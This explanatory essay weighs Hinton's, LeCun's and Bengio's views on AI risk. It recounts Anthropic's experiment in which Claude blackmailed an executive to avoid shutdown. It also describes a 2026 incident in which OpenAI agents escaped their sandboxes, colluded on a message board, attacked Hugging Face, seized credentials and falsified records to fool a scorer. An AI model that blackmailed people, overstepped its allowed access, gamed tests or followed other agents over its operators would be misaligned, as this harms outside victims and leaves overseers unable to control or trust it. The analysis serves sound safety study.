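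Hinton's own explanation allows for both imitation and planning. In July he said the model had learned to blackmail "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet", and then that it had goals it couldn't achieve if someone turned it off. The first point is close to LeCun's complaint that LLMs only imitate people. Fiction is full of machines that refuse to be turned off, and a story that mentions both a shutdown and a secret affair strongly suggests a blackmail scene. Blackmail would harm an executive just as much if the model took the idea from a novel, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model was imitating its training text, better text should help, as should a different kind of system, such as LeCun's. If it worked out that blackmail would serve its goal, any capable planner might do the same unless something forbade it.

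Critics also object that the setting was contrived. Anthropic's researchers showed the model the threat and the secret and deliberately left it few other options. In the May version, Claude Opus 4 preferred milder methods, such as pleading with decision-makers by email, when it had the choice. Hinton leaves all this out when he tells Zhao that the AI "just spontaneously" decides on blackmail. In June 2025, Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

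One result counts against the view that the models were playing along with an obvious test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. A model that was playing along would probably have blackmailed him more often when it thought it was in a test. This isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

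The experiment counters the claim that people would have to design bad intentions into an LLM, because nobody designed the intention to blackmail. It can't show how often agents would blackmail people in ordinary work. It also doesn't test LeCun's proposal, because the models had training and written instructions, not the kind of guardrails he wants. When Anthropic added an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail became much less common but did not stop.

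### Can training remove the motive?

Hinton thinks that selecting training text carefully would make AI less dangerous, though it wouldn't solve the whole problem. He complained to Zhao that companies train LLMs on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no sensible parent would use to teach a child to read.

Anthropic has since tried something similar by adding good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments with older Claude models. They trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own rate of misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from acting as an agent. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act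 and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful, because the model did better on the test but not in separate audits.

These results are good news for both men, because they show that misbehaviour of this kind isn't a fixed property of LLMs and suggest that training can produce something like the penalty in the table. But a low score in one test doesn't show how large the penalty is, or whether it would hold when the stakes were higher. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent that has learned not to blackmail executives might therefore still interfere with its own off switch.

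LeCun could fairly take this as a reason to prefer guardrails that the planner checks every time. Hinton could reply that somebody still has to write guardrails for situations nobody has thought of, and trained behaviour fails in those situations too.

### Mothers, babies and guardrails

In August 2025 Hinton spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He said that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, as Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton said companies' hope of keeping people dominant and AI submissive would fail, because a much smarter system could get round people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He wanted developers to build in "maternal instincts" instead, so that AI would care about people even after they could no longer control it.

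He had used the comparison before. In the Nobel interview, he said that a baby controlling its mother was the only good example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and that evolution had to put a lot of work into it. The proposal to copy this relationship in AI was new in August. Hinton believes that maternal care could survive in an AI even if it were able to rewrite its own code. He told Zhao that most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know that their children would suffer. At Ai4, he admitted that he didn't know how to build such care into an AI technically.

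Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, told the conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and that nobody should have to give up their dignity. LeCun was friendlier, writing on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of objective-driven AI, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun called two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and said that AI would also need many simple ones. The Decoder quoted his example of a robot that must not swing its arm when people are near, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He called such guardrails the AI equivalent of animals' instincts and drives.

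So Hinton and LeCun agree that an AI's concern for people has to be part of how it chooses its actions, and that people have to put it there on purpose. LeCun's post also brings him closer to Hinton's view on drives. He had long argued that machines are safe because they lack the drives evolution gave animals, but he was now recommending that engineers supply some.

Hinton and LeCun disagree about submission. LeCun put it first, and Hinton had just told the conference that it wouldn't work. Hinton told Zhao that "we're the babies", and a mother looks after her baby without taking orders from it. Suppose the traveller going to Lisbon tells the agent to reserve all ten rooms in the guesthouse and cancel nine of them the night before. Submission requires the agent to do it, but empathy with the owner requires it to refuse. If both are strict guardrails, no plan satisfies them, and LeCun's designers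 would have to decide which one takes priority.

Empathy is also much harder to specify than a rule about knives. A programmer can tell the planner to reject any plan that brings a moving arm within a metre of a person. To reject plans that lack empathy, the planner needs a measure of empathy, and the obvious way to get one is to train a neural network on examples of human kindness and cruelty. LeCun's most important guardrail would then be a system that learned its structure from data, and Hinton's objection to trusting such systems would apply to it.

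## AI agents in use and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hinton's argument about subgoals matters in practice only if companies are building agents. In January 2025, LeCun told an audience in Davos that "nobody knows how to do" agentic AI, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He said LLMs could not understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason or make complex plans. He expected a new kind of AI within three to five years that could predict the consequences of its actions, and thought it might lead to real agents.

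### Agents at work

Companies started using AI agents without waiting for the new kind of AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but even half that figure would be a large change in six months. OpenAI researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments in July 2026, and many ran for several days.

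Hinton was therefore right that agents were coming, but that does not refute LeCun's narrower claim that LLM agents can't predict the consequences of their actions. Companies could be using millions of agents that act without foresight. The OpenAI experiments provide some evidence on whether agents have foresight, because the agents left a written record of their reasoning while they broke into another company's computers.

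### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of these three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them computing credits and could remove non-public information from their report.

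OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Under the instructions, the agent had to use one specified flaw in the program, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, isolated from the internet and from the other agents. To measure what the models could do, it left out many of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

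Many of the tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

### The attack

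Warning signs had appeared in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another during training on an internal service that their sandboxes shared. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service. Security staff rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew about, erasing the notes in the process. The people leading the response did not realise that agents had been using the service to communicate.

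OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board that other agents could read. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use.

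Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one, and they turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer.

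The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Over the following days, they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They had already taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

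A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, over unusual activity involving internal credentials. Its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied it to these tests.

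### Foresight and its limits

LeCun's claim at Davos that LLMs can't predict, plan or keep a lasting memory looks too strong in light of the transcripts. One agent considered a trick to interfere with the scorer, but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might have a more than 20 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's own submission. Other agents divided up the work and asked one another to hold off before risky steps. The message board gave them a form of memory that outlasted any single agent.

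He could reply that the agents were working with code, where LLMs do best. 박 reported that he made a similar exception in Seoul in October 2026, saying that today's AI merely reproduces human knowledge outside mathematics and software development. The agents' predictions were also often poor. They repeatedly forecast when their systems would restart and were wrong. Their biggest mistake was about the scorer. If they had predicted its behaviour correctly, they could have submitted their flags on the first night and left Hugging Face alone.

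Better prediction would not have made the agents honest, though, because they would still have passed by cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, so a failure to see this does not explain the attack. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

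### What the agents concealed

Hinton discussed the incident in an interview with *The Atlantic* on 24 September. Ma reported that he said people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents had then worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive human researchers about what they did.

The evidence that agents collaborated is overwhelming, but the evidence that they deceived researchers is thinner. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7 per cent falsified it, in small tests that were easy to spot. Whenever the investigators found a stated reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often looked for ways around automated security checks. They seldom reasoned about deceiving people. The clearest examples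 were aimed at Hugging Face, such as an agent that submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description.

A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered reporting the others to a human, and none that tried. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

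So Hinton overstated how far the agents were trying to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because a falsified record can mislead a person as easily as an automated reader.

### Were they doing what they had been asked?

LeCun told Forlini that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

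He has a good case on the sandboxes. OpenAI says it had tested them and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, but it also admits that it missed early warnings and left its best monitoring switched off. His claim about what people asked for is harder to defend, because the instructions ruled out every route except the specified flaw and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

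The claim is closer to the truth if "asked" includes training. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly tried complicated ways of cheating during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. In that sense the agents did what they had been rewarded for doing. But this means the rewards conflicted with the instructions, and LeCun's assurance that AI systems accomplish the objective people give them is not very reassuring if they can learn a different one in training.

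LeCun's explanation also fits poorly with his own criticism of LLMs. In February he had told Bengio that LLMs are unsafe because they have no objectives, but agents that do exactly what people ask would seem to have one. He could have used the incident to argue for objective-driven AI instead. A planner with a strict guardrail against entering other people's computers would have rejected the attack, provided that its world model represented the computers as someone else's. Designers wouldn't need much imagination to think of that guardrail, unlike one against reserving ten hotel rooms to get a discount on a single room.

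Hinton's reading fits the main course of events better. The agents' objective was to pass the test, and they adopted getting into Hugging Face as a subgoal because they thought it would help. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that an AI much smarter than people would often take control away from them because that is how to get things done. The agents' reasons for joining the attack are consistent with a small-scale version of this. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 joined to get shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. Such general access is an instrumental subgoal. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

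In the same interview, Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, he said, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. Many of the OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of their task even though they understood what was intended, which shows that realising what people want is not enough.

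### Bengio's explanation

On 11 September, Bengio attributed the year's incidents in general to the way companies train LLMs. An LLM first learns to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, so it reproduces patterns that reflect those goals. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then makes behaviour that earns rewards more likely. After training, the system acts as if it were still being rewarded and looks for actions likely to achieve whatever its training rewarded. This may lead it to adopt instrumental subgoals, such as staying in operation. Agents with overlapping goals also have a reason to communicate and work together.

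Bengio presents these as hypotheses. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it does, and makes no claim about consciousness. OpenAI's findings support the part about reinforcement learning. Unauthorised communication became more common during the same training run as the cheating, and OpenAI believes it began as a carry-over from training that allowed agents to cooperate. Neither investigation tested how much of the agents' behaviour came from imitating human text.

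Bengio's phrase about agents coordinating "toward goals nobody had specified" only partly fits this case. OpenAI had specified the goal of passing the test, and most agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of it. His phrase better describes the agents that put their own tasks at risk to help others. Some volunteered for experiments that might end their run, and one decided "Sacrifice rational" when it had little hope of passing.

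This complicates Hinton's prediction that agents will try to stay alive. The agent that started the message board shared its notes with a newer agent that had the same task and a larger budget, as an agent that cares only about its task would. But other agents gave up their own chances in order to help agents with different tasks, which did not serve their original objective. OpenAI's explanation is that agents adopted goals from one another.

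The table sorts four kinds of behaviour by whether anyone had asked for them, and shows how Hinton and LeCun would each have to explain them.

| Behaviour | Asked for? | LeCun | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the target program through the specified flaw | Instructed | The agents obeyed | They pursued their objective | Training taught them to complete tasks |
| Trying for days to solve a very hard task | Implied by the task | Persistence was part of the request | Persistence served the objective | Training rewarded success, so they kept trying |
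| Breaking into Hugging Face | Neither | The request covered anything that might earn a pass | Access was a subgoal of passing | Training for rewards made them seek any route to a pass |
| Risking their own tasks to help agents with other tasks | Neither | Requests from other agents count as being asked | They had taken on the group's objective | Cooperation learned in training carried over |

LeCun's entry in the last row is more plausible than it looks. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its instructions did not cover a real company. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Even if that counts as doing what it was asked, the request came from another agent, and LeCun's case depends on people supplying the objectives.

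### What a better sandbox would change

A secure sandbox would have protected Hugging Face and resolved LeCun's complaint. But the agents would still have looked for ways to cheat, and Hinton is concerned with why they looked for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems combine. Suppose 10,000 agents each try to escape, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. One escape may be enough, because the OpenAI agents shared what they found. Making the sandbox a hundred times harder to escape would cut the probability to about 1 per cent, and so would making each agent a hundred times less likely to try. Only the change to the agents would still help once people used them outside a sandbox.

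OpenAI has evidence that such a change is possible. In a test it designed after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. This supports LeCun's view that better design could have prevented the attack. However, he had mainly blamed the sandboxes, while the improvement in this test came from the agents' software and instructions.

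OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Ma reported that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

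Hinton wants better containment too. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to oversee it. He also told *The Atlantic* that governments should have independent evaluators test models. Such measures can keep an agent contained while its developers study it, but an agent that books a trip needs access to airlines, an inbox and a payment card. Its owner can limit that access but can't remove it without making the agent useless, so the owner has to rely on the agent not to misuse what remains.
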